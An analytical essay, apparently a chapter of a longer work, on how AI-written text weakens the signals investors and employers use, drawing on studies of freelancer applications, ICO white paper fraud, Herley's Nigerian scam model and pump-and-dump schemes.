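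Cowgill and colleagues cite an informal test by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos, as an example of experts gaining more from AI. She and a trained artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results blind. Both improved with AI, but the artist improved much more because she knew how to ask for specific techniques and styles.

Cowgill discussed the paper with Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin on their podcast, in an episode also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* He suspected that AI often helps weaker performers more because many tests have a maximum score that too many people can get close to. A data analysis with no obvious upper limit leaves an expert room to do something a novice with the same software can't. A cover letter doesn't leave much room for that, and a prospectus probably doesn't either.

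### The experiment with job candidates and founders

Cowgill and colleagues then tested the model in 2023 with participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Half of the experiment was about hiring. In the other half, entrepreneurs pitched business ideas to people with investing experience, which is closer to the case of Alder and Birch.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 343 senders each wrote pitches in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. A retail entrepreneur, for example, also had to pitch an education business. Senders were instructed to appear expert in both fields. They first wrote without ChatGPT and then could revise with it. Next, 801 evaluators with experience in the field each read eight pitches, knowing which senders had had access to ChatGPT. They estimated the chance that each sender was a real expert, which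 was true of half of them.

ChatGPT raised the sophistication of the writing from the level of a high school senior to that of a college senior. Evaluators rated the pitches only about 4% better, and their ratings varied less. They thought 45% of senders were experts whether or not ChatGPT was available, but they were less sure which ones when it was. Cowgill and colleagues report that screening errors rose by 4% to 9%. The results were similar for hiring and for startup pitches.

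The 4% is the increase in the evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% is the increase in their squared error on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to nearly perfect answers. On an ordinary scale, the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. Evaluators seem to have hedged more, since the share of nearly perfect answers fell from 22% to 19% and the share of badly wrong ones fell from 17% to 16%.

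Evaluators were also poor at telling experts from novices even without ChatGPT. Always answering "50%" would have given an average squared error of 0.25, which is lower than theirs with or without ChatGPT. Across all pitches, evaluators put the chance that the writer was an expert above 60% for 36% of experts' pitches and 32% of novices' pitches. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, so a favourable judgment was almost no evidence of expertise, and the pitches held little information for AI to remove.

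The overall covariance was −0.012, slightly in favour of novices and only borderline significant. It was −0.034 among senders from English-speaking countries and +0.056 among those from other countries, where ChatGPT helped experts more. Cowgill and colleagues think this is because someone who struggles with English needs to know the field's terms to get good work out of ChatGPT. They also found some evidence that evaluators judged these senders more accurately when ChatGPT was available, though the effect is clear on only one of their two measures. The experts' advantage may well have shrunk, because current models need much less guidance than ChatGPT did in 2023.

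Fradkin objected on the podcast that no real expert in data science would write pitches for $12 an hour, and that no sane investor funds a company on a written pitch alone. He liked the paper as a proof of concept but wouldn't take the numbers literally. Cowgill agreed that it was a proof of concept but disagreed about investors. He said most rejected startups are turned down on the text they send in, before they get a meeting. If he is right, less informative pitches make investors' decisions worse at the stage when they spend the least time on each company.

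When ChatGPT was available, evaluators were willing to pay about 8% more ($39 instead of $37) for other evidence, either a background check on a job candidate or market research on a business idea. In a separate survey, recruiters said they would most like to interview people, while investors preferred market research. Interviews seem to be more informative than documents. *Better Together*, a 2025 paper on AI-assisted recruitment, covers two experiments in which software interviewed the candidates. Finalists picked with the help of the software's interview reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists picked from résumés.

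### From weak applicants to dishonest issuers

Wright told Columbia Business School that the findings are relevant to nearly any field in which persuasion and expertise meet. Selling shares is one of those fields, and some of the results probably carry over. Once readers know that software can write a certain kind of document, they start to discount all such documents within months, including the honest ones. Even if Alder's founder writes every word of the offering statement by hand, investors will treat it as something a machine might have written.

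Small investors may take longer than employers to adjust. Employers on Freelancer.com saw dozens of proposals for every job, but first-time employers still discounted tailoring much less than experienced ones. Someone who buys shares in one tiny company has nothing to compare its prospectus with.

Easier writing may also attract more applicants. After ChatGPT's release, the number of applications per job on Freelancer.com more than doubled, and the share from people who had never been hired on the site rose from about 13% to 21%. Other factors could explain part of these changes. But if easier writing attracts frauds in the same way, the share of honest issuers falls, which weakens every signal.

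The experiments are less useful for predicting how much AI helps any single fraud. Weak freelancers gained the most from AI because their letters had the most room to improve, but Birch's owner may already write very well, or may have paid someone who does. AI might barely improve that first fake prospectus, and matter mainly because it lets the owner produce fifty more at no cost.

We can apply Cowgill's condition to Alder and Birch by replacing expertise with honesty and asking which of them gains more from AI. Alder can give the software two years of test logs and get back a detailed report that a water utility's engineer could check against the utility's own records. Birch has to have the software invent the logs. If someone makes that check, AI has helped Alder more and the documents have become easier to tell apart. Otherwise, Birch's report looks just as good as Alder's. Distrusting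 polished documents wouldn't protect investors either, because Birch can ask for a plainer draft.

A bad hire is also a much smaller mistake than a bad investment. The freelancer's employer risks about a hundred dollars, can split the payment into stages and can ask the site to settle a dispute. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers who lose the signal are slightly better off, because they hire less able workers but pay them less. A lower price can't compensate Birch's investors, because its shares are worthless.

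In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin advises employers to use live interviews and tests, or to hire someone for the first 10% of a job and see how it goes. These checks work well against people who can't do the work, and would catch Birch if investors asked to see the sensor find a leak. They would miss an issuer with a working sensor whose owner plans to run off with the money, or a patient fraud who does the first tenth of the job properly to collect the payment for the rest.

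## What white papers revealed about token offerings that no one checked

In 2017, promoters could flood a market with professional-looking investment documents without a language model. White papers were voluntary and unchecked, and teams could copy from other projects. The boom in initial coin offerings (ICOs), which ended before the European Union wrote rules for white papers, is therefore a good record of what investors can learn from documents when imitation is easy and hardly anyone is held responsible for the text.

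In most initial coin offerings (ICOs), the buyer sent cryptocurrency, usually Ether, to an address the project had published, and a program on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) sent back tokens. Some tokens were supposed to pay for a service the project would build later, while others gave no such right. No auditor tracked how the team spent the money.

### How big the boom was, and how much of it was fraud

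Estimates of how much token offerings raised during the boom differ by a factor of two. *Initial Coin Offerings* (Howell, Niessner and Yermack 2018, revised 2019) cites a total of more than $31 billion between January 2016 and August 2019, while *The Role of Disclosure and Information Intermediaries in an Unregulated Capital Market* (Bourveau, De George and colleagues 2022) puts it at about $15 billion through 2019. The EOS token sale alone raised $4.2 billion, so how a tracker counts one project can change the total a lot. Among the 580 ICOs for which Howell and colleagues could find the amount raised, the median was $7.4 million, about three times what the median Regulation A issuer in Huang's data reported raising.

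Most buyers did badly. EY's *86% of tracked ICOs are below listing price* (2018) followed the leading ICOs of 2017 for a year and found that 30% had lost substantially all their value. Ten tokens accounted for 99% of the gains.

Losing money doesn't prove fraud, and the best-known estimate of fraud is easy to misread because it counts projects regardless of how much they raised. Satis Group, a firm that advised on ICOs, classified about 78% of them as scams. According to CoinDesk's *More Than Three-Quarters of ICOs Were Scams*, the same report found that only 11% of the money had gone to those scams. Satis counted a project as a scam if the people behind it didn't intend to do the promised work, or if people on message boards and websites had called it one. Cryptovest's *80% of 2017's ICOs Were Scams, Says Study* (2018) quotes a fuller version of the definition. It covers any project that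 had posted an address for contributions, so a web page that collected nothing counts as much as a fraud that collected $100 million.

Nearly all of the scam money went to three projects, which CryptoGlobe (2018) lists as Pincoin ($660 million), AriseBank ($600 million) and Savedroid ($50 million). It reports that scams took only 0.3% of the funding without them. CoinDesk gives the scam total as $1.7 billion, but that is inconsistent with the 0.3%, because almost $0.4 billion would remain after subtracting the three. A total of a little over $1.3 billion fits better. The 78% figure was repeated much more widely than the 11%. Daley (2018) noted that a stakeholder group at the EU's securities regulator was repeating it by November 2018.

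Narrower definitions give much lower numbers. A search of press reports and official statements on 1,393 ICOs that ended before July 2018 found suspected or confirmed fraud in 274. The most common kind was phishing, in which criminals trick buyers into sending money to the wrong address, often by impersonating the project. Only 46 cases involved issuers who disappeared with the money, as Birch's owner plans to do. *The Information Content of ICO White Papers* (Florysiak and Schandlbauer, 2019) used reports from visitors to three scam-tracking websites and identified 43 potential frauds among 2,425 white papers.

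| Source of the estimate | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satis Group, as CoinDesk reported it | Projects that never meant to deliver, or that online communities called scams | 78% of projects, 11% of money |
| Press and official reports | Suspected or confirmed fraud by the issuer or by outsiders | 20% |
| The same reports | Issuers who disappeared with the money | 3% |
| The Wall Street Journal | White papers with signs of plagiarism | 19% |
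| Florysiak and Schandlbauer | User reports, on projects that a listing site had already screened | 2% |
| Howell and colleagues | Failure, honest or not: no website, no trading and no other sign of life by November 2018 | 30% |

An investor who picked a project at random in 2017 faced the odds in the first row, at least by count. One who bought only what the big listing sites showed faced a lower risk of fraud, though surely above 2%, because the site in the fifth row deleted projects once it suspected fraud.

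### What the white papers contained

Bourveau and colleagues studied 2,113 ICOs held between March 2014 and October 2018 by teams in more than 100 countries. Half of the white papers were between 18 and 37 pages long. Overall, 81% of the white papers included a product roadmap, 71% named the team and described their careers, and 65% gave some information on how the project would spend the money. Only 4% mentioned risks specific to the venture, and fewer than 2% gave any financial information or projections.

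A prospectus must cover both financial results and risks. Bourveau and colleagues attribute their absence partly to the youth of the projects. That is a reasonable explanation for the missing financial results but not for the missing risks, since an untested product from a new team has plenty of them. By Grossman's argument, buyers should have assumed the worst about every project that left out its risks, yet they sent billions of dollars. When 96% of issuers omit the same subject, buyers may come to regard the omission as normal.

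In *Initial Coin Offerings, Blockchain Technology, and White Paper Disclosures*, Feng, Li and colleagues used white papers to rate the blockchains that issuers planned to build or adopt. They concluded that over half of the projects did not need a blockchain.

### What raised money

Disclosure was associated with successful fundraising, even though buyers could verify little of it. Bourveau and colleagues found that projects were more likely to raise money if their white papers were longer, were more technical, or described the management and the team's incentives. Projects that published their source code, posted a video or were active on social media were also more likely to succeed. Pastwa, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the black box of ICO white papers*, sorted the sentences of 5,210 white papers into 30 topics and found that successful projects gave much more space to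 the technical details of blockchains and of mining, the computing work that secures some of them. Those topics were weak predictors of how a token performed once it was trading.

Moro, Gartner and Belghitar cite an earlier analysis that found no link between publishing a white paper and reaching the minimum fundraising target. That is consistent with the sample that Howell and colleagues collected, in which 86% of issuers had a white paper, so having one did little to set an issuer apart.

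Buyers also say they read these documents. In a survey of ICO investors that Pastwa and colleagues cite, 31.5% said they read the white paper in detail and tried to understand everything, and only 3.1% generally didn't read it. People probably overstate how carefully they read, and even careful readers couldn't have told from the document whether its contents were true.

On ICObench, one of the largest websites that rated token offerings, volunteers who called themselves experts scored projects, and the site's formula produced another score. Bourveau and colleagues found that disclosure was more closely tied to raising money when a project had a rating. Projects that disclosed little or nothing were significantly less likely to raise money if a site had rated them than if no site had. In *How Disclosure and Information Intermediaries Strengthen the Credibility of Initial Coin Offerings*,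 on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers conclude that outside scrutiny served as a kind of certification. They also report that highly rated tokens had better returns and failed less often in the long run.

Florysiak and Schandlbauer give reasons to doubt that the raters certified much. The site's staff checked whether a white paper contained certain kinds of information but did not judge its content or originality. The experts' scores followed features anyone could count, such as team size and the number of social media channels, and were practically unrelated to how much new information the white paper held. The press also reported that experts were selling their ratings. Barth, Laturnus and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicted Analysts and Initial Coin Offerings*, found that reciprocal dealings between experts and members of ICO teams biased the experts' scores.

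A rating of this kind can make buyers focus more on disclosure without making the disclosure any truer. Projects that left boxes empty got lower ratings, but a fraud could fill in the boxes. Benebit, a fraud that raised $2.7 million, had high ratings from review sites. Its promoters had posted on social media for more than a year, spent about $500,000 on marketing, and used photos of a British school's employees as its "team". They took in more than five times what they spent, an example of why burned money doesn't deter investment frauds.

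### Which documents went with less fraud

Researchers who looked for signs of honesty rather than fundraising success found far fewer useful ones. In *Credible Disclosure Signals in Unregulated Markets*, Hu, Leone and Zhang (2020) tested qualities that matter in regulated filings, including specificity, originality and readability. The only feature that predicted a lower likelihood of fraud was the length of the passages about the project itself, not the length of the other text.

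For Alder, the project-specific part would describe the sensor, the pipes it has been tried on and the people who tried it, while a ten-page history of Bitcoin would be padding. Hu and colleagues found that investors didn't fully distinguish the two, so scams could get funding by adding enough uninformative text to match the length of good projects. Specificity's failure as a sign of legitimacy is a little surprising, since researchers usually measure it by how densely a text uses names, numbers and dates. Perhaps scattering numbers through a page was easier than describing one project for many pages.

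The data on 1,393 ICOs from press and official reports are more discouraging, because hardly anything in the white papers predicted fraud. For example, 45.4% of the clean projects said how they would use the money, against 28.5% of the fraudulent ones, but this difference disappeared in an analysis that took the projects' other features into account. Even without that adjustment, the likelihood ratio was only 1.6, so seeing a budget would have raised an investor's estimate that a project was clean from 80%, the sample's share of clean projects, to about 87%.

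The strongest predictor of fraud was the amount raised. Fraudulent ICOs took in an average of $41.4 million, compared with $18.8 million for all ICOs. Big sales may tempt more people to steal, but they also attract more reporters, who find more of the frauds.

The other predictor was publishing source code, which was unexpectedly linked to more fraud. Projects that had put their code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software, were about seven percentage points more likely to be linked to a fraud. The increase came from outsiders, whose phishing and hacking made up 65% of the fraud cases at projects with public code and 44% at the others. Issuers ran off with the money less often where the code was public.

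One explanation is that criminals read the code and look for weaknesses. In 2016, a hacker did this to the DAO, an investment fund run by software, and diverted about $50 million. But phishing doesn't require access to the code. During CoinDash's sale in July 2017, an attacker changed the payment address on its website and collected 43,000 Ether in seven minutes. Part of the explanation may be that projects with public code look serious enough to be worth impersonating. Either way, a buyer could lose everything even if the project was honest.

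Florysiak and Schandlbauer analyzed the text with a different method, designed for prospectuses. They counted how often each white paper used each word or phrase, giving less weight to those that many papers use. They then measured how closely a blend of recent white papers and white papers from the same industry could reproduce those weighted counts. They called the part that the blend reproduced "standard" content and the rest "informative".

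Across the whole sample, neither kind of content was related to fraud. Florysiak and Schandlbauer found links only when they split the sample. Suspected frauds had more informative white papers in 2017 and in industries with few competitors, but less informative ones in 2018 and in crowded industries. They suggest that frauds tried to blend in when there were many other offerings and promoted themselves when there were few. That is plausible, but they had only 41 frauds to divide among these groups, and almost any pattern could be explained afterwards.

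Their measure is also poorly suited to catching Birch. It detects words that other papers don't use, whether or not the claims are true, so a detailed account of an imaginary leak sensor would count as highly informative. By their figures, doubling the length of a white paper also goes with an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations in its score for informative content.

The later version of the paper, *Experts or Charlatans?* (2018, revised 2022), gives a more favorable account of white papers. It finds that better issuers write more informative ones, but that investors follow the expert ratings, which "jam" the signal. Once a token is trading, informative content is associated with higher returns and the ratings stop mattering, which is hard to reconcile with what Bourveau and colleagues found about ratings and returns. The finding on informative content deserves modest weight because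 the 2019 draft found the opposite, with lower returns over the first 22 days.

### Which projects were still alive

Howell and colleagues asked a third question, whether the project became a working business. They checked which of 1,520 issuers still showed any sign of activity in November 2018, and counted the people who named the issuer as their employer on LinkedIn. By July 2019 the median issuer had four such employees. The researchers deliberately didn't use the amount raised as a measure of success, because too much cash causes its own problems, such as founders who no longer need to please anyone.

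Issuers did better on at least one of these measures if they had published a white paper, included a budget, locked up the team's own tokens for a time, or raised venture capital before the ICO. Earlier venture capital was among the strongest predictors, though only 9% of issuers had it. Issuers whose founder had started a company before had about 49% more employees, and issuers whose tokens gave access to a product or service had about 36% more than issuers of other tokens.

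Some of these measures rely on issuers' own claims. Howell and colleagues classified founders as experienced if they claimed on LinkedIn to have founded a company. The employee count also comes from LinkedIn, so a fraudulent issuer that maintained ten fake profiles would have looked like a growing firm. Few probably did this in 2018, because they had no financial reason to maintain profiles a year after the sale.

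### Why the studies disagree

Studies of the same boom disagree largely because they measure different outcomes. The amount raised reflects what buyers believed. A scam that fools everyone counts as a success by that measure, so a feature associated with raising more money may simply be persuasive. Survival depends on competence and luck as well as honesty. Including a budget, for instance, was associated with survival but hardly helped to predict fraud. That makes sense if budgets mostly distinguish organised honest teams from disorganised ones, since an organised fraudster can write a budget too.

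The samples also differ. Satis counted web pages that may never have raised any money, whereas Florysiak and Schandlbauer started from a site that screened projects and removed suspected frauds. That kind of sample leaves out the most obvious fakes, which a reader could have spotted from the text. Some fraudsters may not have wanted a flawless document, since visible mistakes can keep sceptics away.

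Undetected frauds are a harder problem, because researchers have to count them as honest. A founder who spends the money on himself, posts a few updates and then blames the market looks just like an honest founder whose startup failed. These errors can make a feature of the text look far more useful for detecting fraud than it is.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 projects are honest and 400 are frauds, and that investigators catch half of the frauds. Suppose also that 60% of the honest projects have detailed white papers, as do 60% of the uncaught frauds, because their promoters are careful, but only 20% of the caught frauds do. A researcher who counts the uncaught frauds as honest finds detailed papers in 60% of the apparently honest projects and 20% of the known frauds, a likelihood ratio of 3. But 40% of all the frauds have detailed papers, so the true ratio is 1.5.

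The error could also be in the opposite direction. If detail gives investigators more to check, they will catch detailed frauds more often. Known frauds would then be more detailed than frauds in general, and Hu and colleagues' finding would understate how rare detail is among frauds. These data can't show which error is larger.

### What AI can copy

For most of the features that went with money, survival or honesty, copying was cheap in 2017 and is nearly free now.

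| Feature | What a fraud needed in 2017 | What a fraud needs now |
|---|---|---|
| Long, technical text | A writer, or a white paper to copy | Minutes with a chatbot |
| Roadmap and budget | Some invention | Minutes with a chatbot |
| Team with photos and biographies | Stolen photos, which an image search could trace | Generated faces, which have no original to find |
| Public code | A programmer, or a standard template | A coding model, unless someone tests the software |
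| High rating based on a checklist | Filled-in boxes, or a paid expert | Filled-in boxes, or a paid expert |
| Earlier venture capital | A false claim that a call to the investor would expose | The same |

Code was a weaker sign of legitimacy than it looked even then, because 73% of the tokens whose sales Howell and colleagues examined in detail used an off-the-shelf template. The average project's main code repository had more than 2,100 recorded revisions and 44 outside contributors, though, which would have been tedious to fake by hand. Software can now produce both. But a buyer with the skill can run code, unlike prose, and see whether it does what the white paper promises.

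The last row is different because someone other than the issuer can confirm the fact. Issuers often lied about such facts. Titanium Blockchain claimed partnerships with Boeing, PayPal and Walt Disney. DeClouds said that a German bank had invested 5 million euros, and its founders then disappeared with the buyers' money. A chatbot would have improved the wording of these claims, but a phone call to the supposed partner or investor would have exposed them just as quickly.

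Project-specific detail was the one textual feature that Hu and colleagues linked to less fraud. How AI affects this signal is hard to judge because their data come from before ChatGPT. Any answer is an inference that depends on why detail was a good sign before.

Detail in a white paper may have helped distinguish legitimate offerings because it was laborious to invent, so many frauds padded instead. If so, that signal is probably gone, because language models can now invent the detail. Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com stopped being evidence of effort for much the same reason.

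Detail may also have mattered because it gave readers something to check. Someone could ask any utility named in Birch's white paper and find out that the test never happened. If each specific claim has a 2% chance of being checked, a vague paper with five claims has about a 10% chance of exposure, while one with 40 has about a 55% chance. AI doesn't directly change these odds, so a cautious fraudster would still prefer to be vague, and detail would remain a fairly good sign of legitimacy.

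But the 2% chance per claim may not hold. If the number of detailed white papers rises tenfold and the number of people checking stays the same, the chance falls to 0.2%, and the paper with 40 claims has less than an 8% chance of exposure. Birch can then add as much detail as it likes with little risk. Software could raise the chance of exposure by automatically comparing a white paper's claims with company registers and news archives, at least for facts that leave a public trace, which a sensor test at a small water utility probably doesn't.

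A phone call to one of the utilities would still expose Birch, but a buyer with $500 at stake has little reason to spend an hour on it, and each buyer can hope that someone else has already called.

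## Why some frauds made obvious mistakes on purpose

A buyer who sends a fraudulent project a list of hard questions takes up the fraudster's time. Until recently a person had to write the answers, so some fraudsters had a reason to discourage careful buyers from getting in touch, for example by making mistakes those buyers would notice.

### Why an absurd email can earn more than a plausible one

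The best-known version of this argument comes from Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), he looked at emails that promise a share of a fortune to anyone who first sends some money. Of the emails collected on one website, 51% placed the fortune in Nigeria and another 34% elsewhere in West Africa. By 2011, Google was suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed the country's name. Herley thought that people who could invent stolen millions and near-death escapes could also have placed the fortune in another country.

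Herley argued that an obviously implausible story saves the fraudster work. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but somebody has to handle every reply by hand, and that work is wasted on people who grow suspicious and never pay. A story about Nigerian millions keeps most of them from replying. It also puts off some people who would have paid. But Herley guessed that only one person in 10,000 or 100,000, or even fewer, would fall for the scheme, so avoiding everyone else mattered more.

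Suppose a plausible email brings 10,000 replies and an absurd one brings 400, and each victim is worth $1,000 to the fraudster.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 400 |
| People who pay | 50 | 20 |
| Profit if each sceptic costs $10 to answer | −$49,500 | $16,200 |
| Profit if each sceptic costs $0.10 to answer | $49,005 | $19,962 |

Herley did not test two such emails against each other. His evidence is that real scam emails look the way his theory predicts. The senders didn't need to understand why these emails worked, since copying what had worked for others would have led them to the same emails.

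Phua, Sang and colleagues, in *Don't trust, verify*, apply the same reasoning to the issuer of a fraudulent ICO. Let g be the profit from a naive investor, who will pay, and c the cost of answering a sceptic, who won't. If a share z of investors is naive, approaching everyone earns z·g − (1 − z)·c per person, which is positive only if z is greater than c/(g + c). With g at $1,000 and c at $10, more than about one in 100 investors must be naive. If c falls to $0.10, the threshold falls to about one in 10,000.

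When approaching everyone isn't profitable, the fraudster can add mistakes to change who responds. Another mistake is worth making if it drives away more than g/c sceptics for every naive investor it loses, which is 100 sceptics when c is $10 and 10,000 when c is $0.10. The absurd email in the table drives away 319 sceptics for every naive investor it loses, which is enough when c is $10 but far too few when c is $0.10. The two emails earn the same when a sceptic costs about $3.13 to answer.

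A fraudster who spends no time or money answering replies has no reason to put anyone off. Phua and colleagues point out that fake banking websites are typically carefully made, because victims type in their details without talking to anybody. This contrast supports the theory, although a fake bank page also has to look right because it imitates a page the victim knows.

### Conflicting facts in token offerings

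ICO issuers advertised on listing websites, usually by filling in a form on each one. Phua and colleagues suspected that fraudulent issuers used conflicting entries to screen out skeptical investors, much as email scammers screened out skeptical readers by mentioning Nigeria. Every month from August 2018 to August 2019, they copied ICO entries from five of these sites, covering 5,935 offerings. They compared 13 facts, including the dates, the fundraising limit and the currencies accepted. In 34% of the offerings, at least one fact differed between sites when the offering first appeared in the data. AdHive, for example, was listed with a fundraising limit of $17.49 million on one site and $12 million on two others.

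Phua and colleagues identified scams by starting with allegations on DeadCoins, a website where users report them, and keeping the 115 cases they could also find in regulators' statements, the press or online forums. About 4% of the offerings with a conflict were on this list, compared with 1% of the rest. They estimate that having at least one conflict more than tripled the risk that an offering would turn out to be a scam.

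That estimate is probably too high, because it doesn't adjust for how many sites listed the offering. Listings can conflict only if an ICO appears on more than one site, and each additional site creates more chances for a conflict and exposes the ICO to more people who can report it. Once Phua and colleagues adjusted for this and for when the sale began, each additional conflict raised the risk by 14%, down from 25%. The rounded rates imply that roughly two thirds of the known scams had a conflict, compared with a third of the other offerings. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, so a conflict was some evidence of fraud but far from proof.

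If conflicts drove sceptics away, the remaining buyers should look less experienced, and they did. The typical wallet (an account on the blockchain) holding tokens from an offering with conflicts was worth 60% less than the typical wallet for other offerings, and held 20% fewer kinds of token. On the discussion site Reddit, posts about these offerings drew 47% fewer questions, after adjusting for forum size. A small wallet doesn't always mean a naive owner, though. It could belong to someone cautious who was trying out ICOs with a little money, or who kept the rest in another wallet.

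Celebrity endorsements were a much stronger warning sign: endorsed offerings had about 25 times the scam risk. But Phua and colleagues found the endorsements by searching the web and the press, and a fraud with a famous promoter is more likely to make the news, so part of that difference reflects publicity.

### How many scams nobody reported

The 115 known scams are 2% of the sample. To estimate how many more went undetected, Phua and colleagues fitted two equations together, one for the chance that an offering was a scam and one for the chance that a scam was detected. Separating the two requires a variable that affects the number of scams but not their detection. They used excitement about cryptocurrency just before the launch, because they expected more frauds to launch when buyers were eager.

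When the researchers measured excitement by Google searches and recent price rises, they estimated that nearly 40% of the offerings were scams, which would mean that only about one scam in 20 was ever exposed. The estimate fell to 29% when they used downloads of trading apps instead, and to 21% when they used visits to Wikipedia's page on ICOs. All of these figures assume that excitement didn't affect detection, but a crowded, enthusiastic market may well have made frauds harder to spot.

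The estimated losses are even less certain. Phua and colleagues multiplied 40% of the offerings by the average amount raised, $5.07 million, and got $12 billion, which assumes that scams raised as much as other projects. A later version of the paper, *The economics of financial scams* (2023), classifies almost half of the offerings as possible scams but estimates losses of only a little over $6 billion. It seems safest to say that between a fifth and a half of the offerings may have been scams, and even a fifth would be ten times the number caught.

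### Were the mistakes deliberate?

Two websites can disagree because someone mistyped a date or forgot to update it. Phua and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Thomas Bourveau, whose research on ICO disclosure is discussed earlier, criticised the tests when he discussed the paper at a conference.

About 60% of the issuers hired paid advisers, who often worked on several offerings. If the conflicts were random typing errors, they shouldn't depend on who advised whom. Offerings with more connections through shared advisers had more conflicts, but the better-connected half had only about 6% more. This counts against random errors, although one sloppy adviser filling in forms for ten clients would produce the same pattern.

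Nothing in the data suggests that advisers lost business because of contradictory listings. In a 2022 conference presentation, Phua and colleagues reported that advisers to offerings with such listings found further work at a 17% higher rate than other advisers. With fuller controls, the difference shrank to 9% and was only borderline significant. The researchers suggest that dishonest issuers sought these advisers out.

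Another test checked whether issuers with conflicting entries were less competent. They were about as likely as others to publish their code or a security audit, and they raised about as much money. Bourveau objects in his discussion slides, *Trust But Verify* (2022), that comparing the money raised works only if buyers could tell good projects from bad ones. The last section gave many reasons to doubt that they could.

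Phua and colleagues also found that each news article about American action against crypto offerings lowered the odds of a conflict in offerings that appeared the following month by about 20%. Issuers already on the sites didn't correct their entries any more often after such news. The researchers conclude that conflicts fell because dishonest issuers were staying away, not just because honest ones were taking more care. Bourveau replies that the listing sites may have taken more care instead.

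His most basic objection is that nobody has directly shown that an issuer gave different facts to different sites. He also doubts that a mix-up over which countries had banned an offering, for example, would put off a sophisticated buyer, because white papers made far more outrageous claims.

Conflicting facts about an ICO were also harder to notice than the word "Nigeria" in an email, because investors had to compare two websites to find them. Buyers could also pay into an ICO without talking to anyone. Phua and colleagues assume that an issuer who ignored questions would look suspicious, but issuers could probably have ignored many questions without raising suspicion. Conflicting facts were a real but modest warning sign, and no one has proven that issuers planted them.

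### When answering sceptics costs almost nothing

Herley's model predicts that fraudsters will make fewer deliberate mistakes as answering replies takes less work. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, drew this lesson from Herley's paper soon after ChatGPT appeared. They argued that the labour of persuading people who replied had limited scams, and that language models would do this work. A subtler approach could then catch far more people than the Nigerian story did. Manish Goregaokar similarly warned on the podcast Complex Systems that people who had felt safe because they could see through the Nigerian prince scam could no longer rely on that.

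Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, measured the cost of such conversations by simulating 1,200 of them about a small advance-fee scam, with AI models playing both seller and buyer. They cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each, and 737 ended with the buyer paying. The most guarded buyers, who wanted to know that they were dealing with a person they could find again, paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller played along, while more trusting buyers paid in about 90%. The cost is the more useful result, since the buyers were also models and these rates can't be read as rates for people.

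In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people each spent a week exchanging messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were people. Compliance with requests was 46% for the AI and 18% for the human, and participants also reported trusting the AI more. With only 22 participants, the compliance gap is about six people, so this is weak evidence that AI persuades better than humans, but it makes it hard to argue that an AI would be much worse.

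Nobody seems to have measured whether fraudulent offerings now contain fewer mistakes, so what follows about investment fraud is an inference. At 1.5 cents per sceptic and $1,000 per victim, a fraudster profits from approaching everyone if at least one person in about 66,000 is naive. That rate is within the range Herley guessed for the Nigerian email. An investment fraud would need longer conversations than Squire's, most of which ended within a few messages. But even at 100 times the cost, about $1.50 per sceptic, the plausible email in the table earns more than the absurd one.

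Birch would therefore have little reason to discourage any reader and would want its offering to look as good as Alder's to everyone. If frauds came to contradict themselves only as often as honest issuers do, the likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to 1, and contradictions would no longer help investors identify fraud. The ratio could even fall below 1 if frauds used software to keep their listings consistent while small honest issuers still typed theirs by hand. The common advice to watch for clumsy wording would then steer investors away from honest companies more often than from frauds.

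Besides taking up a fraudster's time, some sceptics complain to a regulator or warn other buyers. If one in 10,000 does so and the fraudster loses $100,000 as a result, each sceptic still costs $10 on average, however cheaply software answers their questions. A fraudster who fears exposure may go on avoiding careful people.

A fraud may screen out false victims during the conversation, where other investors can't see it. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models scammers who look for signs that the other party isn't a genuine victim, so as not to reveal things like the accounts they use. It describes an arms race in which scammers use AI to detect scambaiters, who pose as victims to waste a scammer's time or collect evidence, and scambaiters use AI to play victims convincingly. Herley had recommended adding such false victims because they make fraud less profitable. If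 scammers can use software to answer them for pennies, wasting a scammer's time achieves little, and the evidence scambaiters collect matters more.

If an investor asks Birch for the names of the eleven utilities, the friendly replies may stop. That would also be a warning sign, although Alder, with one employee, might be slow to answer too.

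## Pump-and-dump schemes and the investors who buy anyway

If Alder's shares traded on an exchange, promoters could run a pump-and-dump without Alder knowing, by spreading a false rumour that a big city was about to order 10,000 sensors. People who believed the rumour would lose much of their money even if every sentence in Alder's prospectus were true. Signals of an issuer's honesty help less against a pump-and-dump than against Birch, because the false claim often comes from someone other than the issuer.

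### What each step takes

The promoters need to control most of the float, meaning the shares that outsiders can trade. For example, a company might sell 2 million shares at $4 in its IPO, with promoters getting 1.5 million of them through accounts in other people's names. The promoters then persuade 2,000 people to invest $5,000 each. Those people want $10 million of stock, but the other 500,000 shares are worth only $2 million at the offering price, so the price rises. If the promoters sell 1.25 million shares at an average of $8, they collect the whole $10 million for shares that cost them $5 million. Once the new money runs out, the price collapses. The same $10 million would barely move the price of a company with a $10 billion float.

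Other traders make the effect bigger. *Pump and dump scammers put regulators on high alert* (2025), a warning from Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, describes traders who watch small stocks for sudden rises and rush to buy without having heard the rumour.

| Step | What the promoters need | What free text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the float | Cash, a small float, and brokerage accounts that hide who is buying | Almost nothing |
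| Promote | A story, an audience, and people to answer questions | The story and the answers cost almost nothing, but the audience may still cost money |
| Sell | Many buyers at the same moment, and a broker who accepts the orders | A little, because software can coach many buyers at once |
| Keep the money after the collapse | Accounts that the authorities can't trace or reach | Almost nothing |

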